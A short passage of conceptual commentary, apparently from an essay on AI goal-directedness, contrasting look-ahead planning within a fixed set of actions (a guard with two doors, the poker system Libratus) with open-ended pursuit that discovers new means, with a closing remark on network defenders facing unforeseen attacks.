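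This guard looks several nights ahead and accepts a worse result now for a better one later. He still has only two doors, can't look for a third door, and has a fixed loss. Libratus likewise evaluated how the rest of a hand might go, and then the next hand began with new cards. How far a system looks ahead doesn't determine whether it can add to its own list of means, so planning within a task doesn't amount to open-ended pursuit.

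Robust play and open-ended goal pursuit may still go together in practice. Soares is thinking of projects so long and messy that nobody could list the useful actions at the start, and a planner that can't discover new ones would get stuck. Defenders face the same problem to the extent that their opponents keep finding actions the defenders didn't know were possible. That never happens in poker, but it probably happens often in a large computer network, where even the engineers don't know every way in.
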